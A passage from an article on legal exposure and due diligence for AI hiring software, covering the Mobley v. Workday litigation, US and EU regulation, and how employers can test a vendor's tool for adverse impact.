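The opinion doesn't bind the courts. Husch Blackwell reports that former leaders of the federal agencies argue it contradicts years of Supreme Court decisions and relies heavily on a concurrence that only Justice Scalia signed. The National Law Review notes that the EEOC itself says its plan to rescind the Uniform Guidelines wouldn't affect how other agencies apply them. *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (Maurer, 2026) quotes experts who advise employers to keep analysing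 adverse impact and validating their tests. Employers have good reason to follow that advice, because applicants can still sue without the EEOC's help.

### The case against Workday

The most prominent suit of this kind is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. According to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs also allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff and may therefore reproduce old biases. Workday disputes this. Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the disparate-impact claims proceed.

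Workday argues that employers, not Workday, decide whom to reject. But the court accepted that Workday could plausibly be its customers' "agent", because those employers had allegedly handed it their traditional task of advancing and rejecting candidates (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026).

On June 22, 2026, Lin also allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday can be directly liable under that law for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. Living in another state doesn't bar an applicant's claim, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from California. Lin let one plaintiff pursue a claim that the software uses signs of illness, such as medical leave, as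 a proxy for disability. She dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs hadn't asked permission to add it. These rulings don't decide whether Workday's tools discriminate.

The plaintiffs asked in September to sue on behalf of all affected applicants, and Workday opposed them in November. One of its arguments is a rough version of the comparison with human hiring. Bot Mutiny reports that Workday argues the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. But people who join such a suit have mostly been rejected, so they would describe rejections whether or not the software made them more likely. A useful comparison would need the rejection rates of similar applicants at both kinds of employer. Lin will hear the arguments on March 9, 2027.

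An earlier ruling matters more to software buyers. Workday states publicly that it tests its products for bias, and the plaintiffs asked for the test data. In May 2026 a magistrate judge denied the request because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*. Publicizing the tests didn't oblige Workday to reveal the results. The three lawyers recommend that other companies have their legal counsel direct bias testing so that it stays confidential. This protects a vendor in court, but it also prevents customers from using the results to judge the tool.

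### City, state and European rules

New York City's audit law at least makes some results public, but an employer can comply without comparing the tool with the process it replaced or showing that the scores predict job performance. Enforcement has also been weak. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, gives the maximum penalty as $1,500 per violation per day and mentions a December 2025 state comptroller's audit of the law's enforcement. The city had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

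Since October 2025, California's regulations on automated decisions in employment have required employers to keep the relevant data for four years. They also make a company's testing for bias, or its failure to test, relevant when someone brings a claim. Mills reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

The EU's AI Act classifies recruitment tools as high-risk, so they need a conformity assessment and continued monitoring, as Gao and colleagues note. The Act originally set these duties to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, so a European buyer shouldn't assume a vendor has already completed the assessment.

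### What a buyer should ask for

A buyer should ask for results for each position, because a pooled figure can hide adverse impact in particular jobs. The Uniform Guidelines assess disparities job by job, as Bommasani and colleagues point out. The vendor should give the number of applicants and the number who passed in each group, since a ratio based on 30 people is unreliable. A large employer should expect some false alarms. In the pymetrics data, 136 of 772 positions showed adverse impact on Black applicants before the researchers corrected for running so many tests, and 82 did afterwards.

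These results should use the employer's own cut-off. Pymetrics based its published figures on two categories, recommended and not recommended, but some clients sorted applicants into three or five tiers. A client that interviewed only the top tier couldn't have learned its impact ratio from those figures.

The employer also needs to know which outcome the tool predicts, whose opinions went into it, and how well the scores predicted that outcome before any statistical correction. It should ask which other versions of the model the vendor tested and why it chose this one. Given the ruling on Workday's test data, the employer should make access to these results part of the contract.

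Even complete answers describe other employers' applicants or past ones. To find out how the tool would do with its current applicants, the employer can run a trial in which the recruiters and the tool assess the same applications without seeing each other's verdicts. It then interviews everyone whom either would advance, without telling the interviewers who chose whom. If that is too many interviews, it can draw a random sample from each list. Only the applicants on whom the recruiters and the tool disagreed help show which is better.

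A short trial may not show whether a small difference is real. In the invented example, suppose the recruiters and the original tool chose 120 of the same people from group B. The recruiters also chose 110 people the tool did not, and the tool chose 101 the recruiters did not. With 211 disagreements, two equally favourable methods would often differ by nine by chance. The difference of 86 in good workers is much harder to attribute to chance, but the employer will see it only after the new hires have been in the job for some time.

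The trial still leaves out the applicants whom both methods reject, and once the tool is in use the employer won't see how anyone it turns down would have performed. To fix this, the employer should interview a few rejected applicants chosen at random. The original tool in the example rejects 1,445 people. If the employer interviews 72 of them, about one in twenty, and judges that 21 would do the job well, it can estimate that the tool has rejected around 420 good workers. Because the sample is small, the true number could be anywhere from about 270 to 570, but the estimate improves as the employer repeats the exercise in later rounds. To avoid relying on its interviewers' opinions, the employer should also hire some of those who do well and follow their work. It should start a new sample whenever the vendor replaces the model, because the new model may reject different people.
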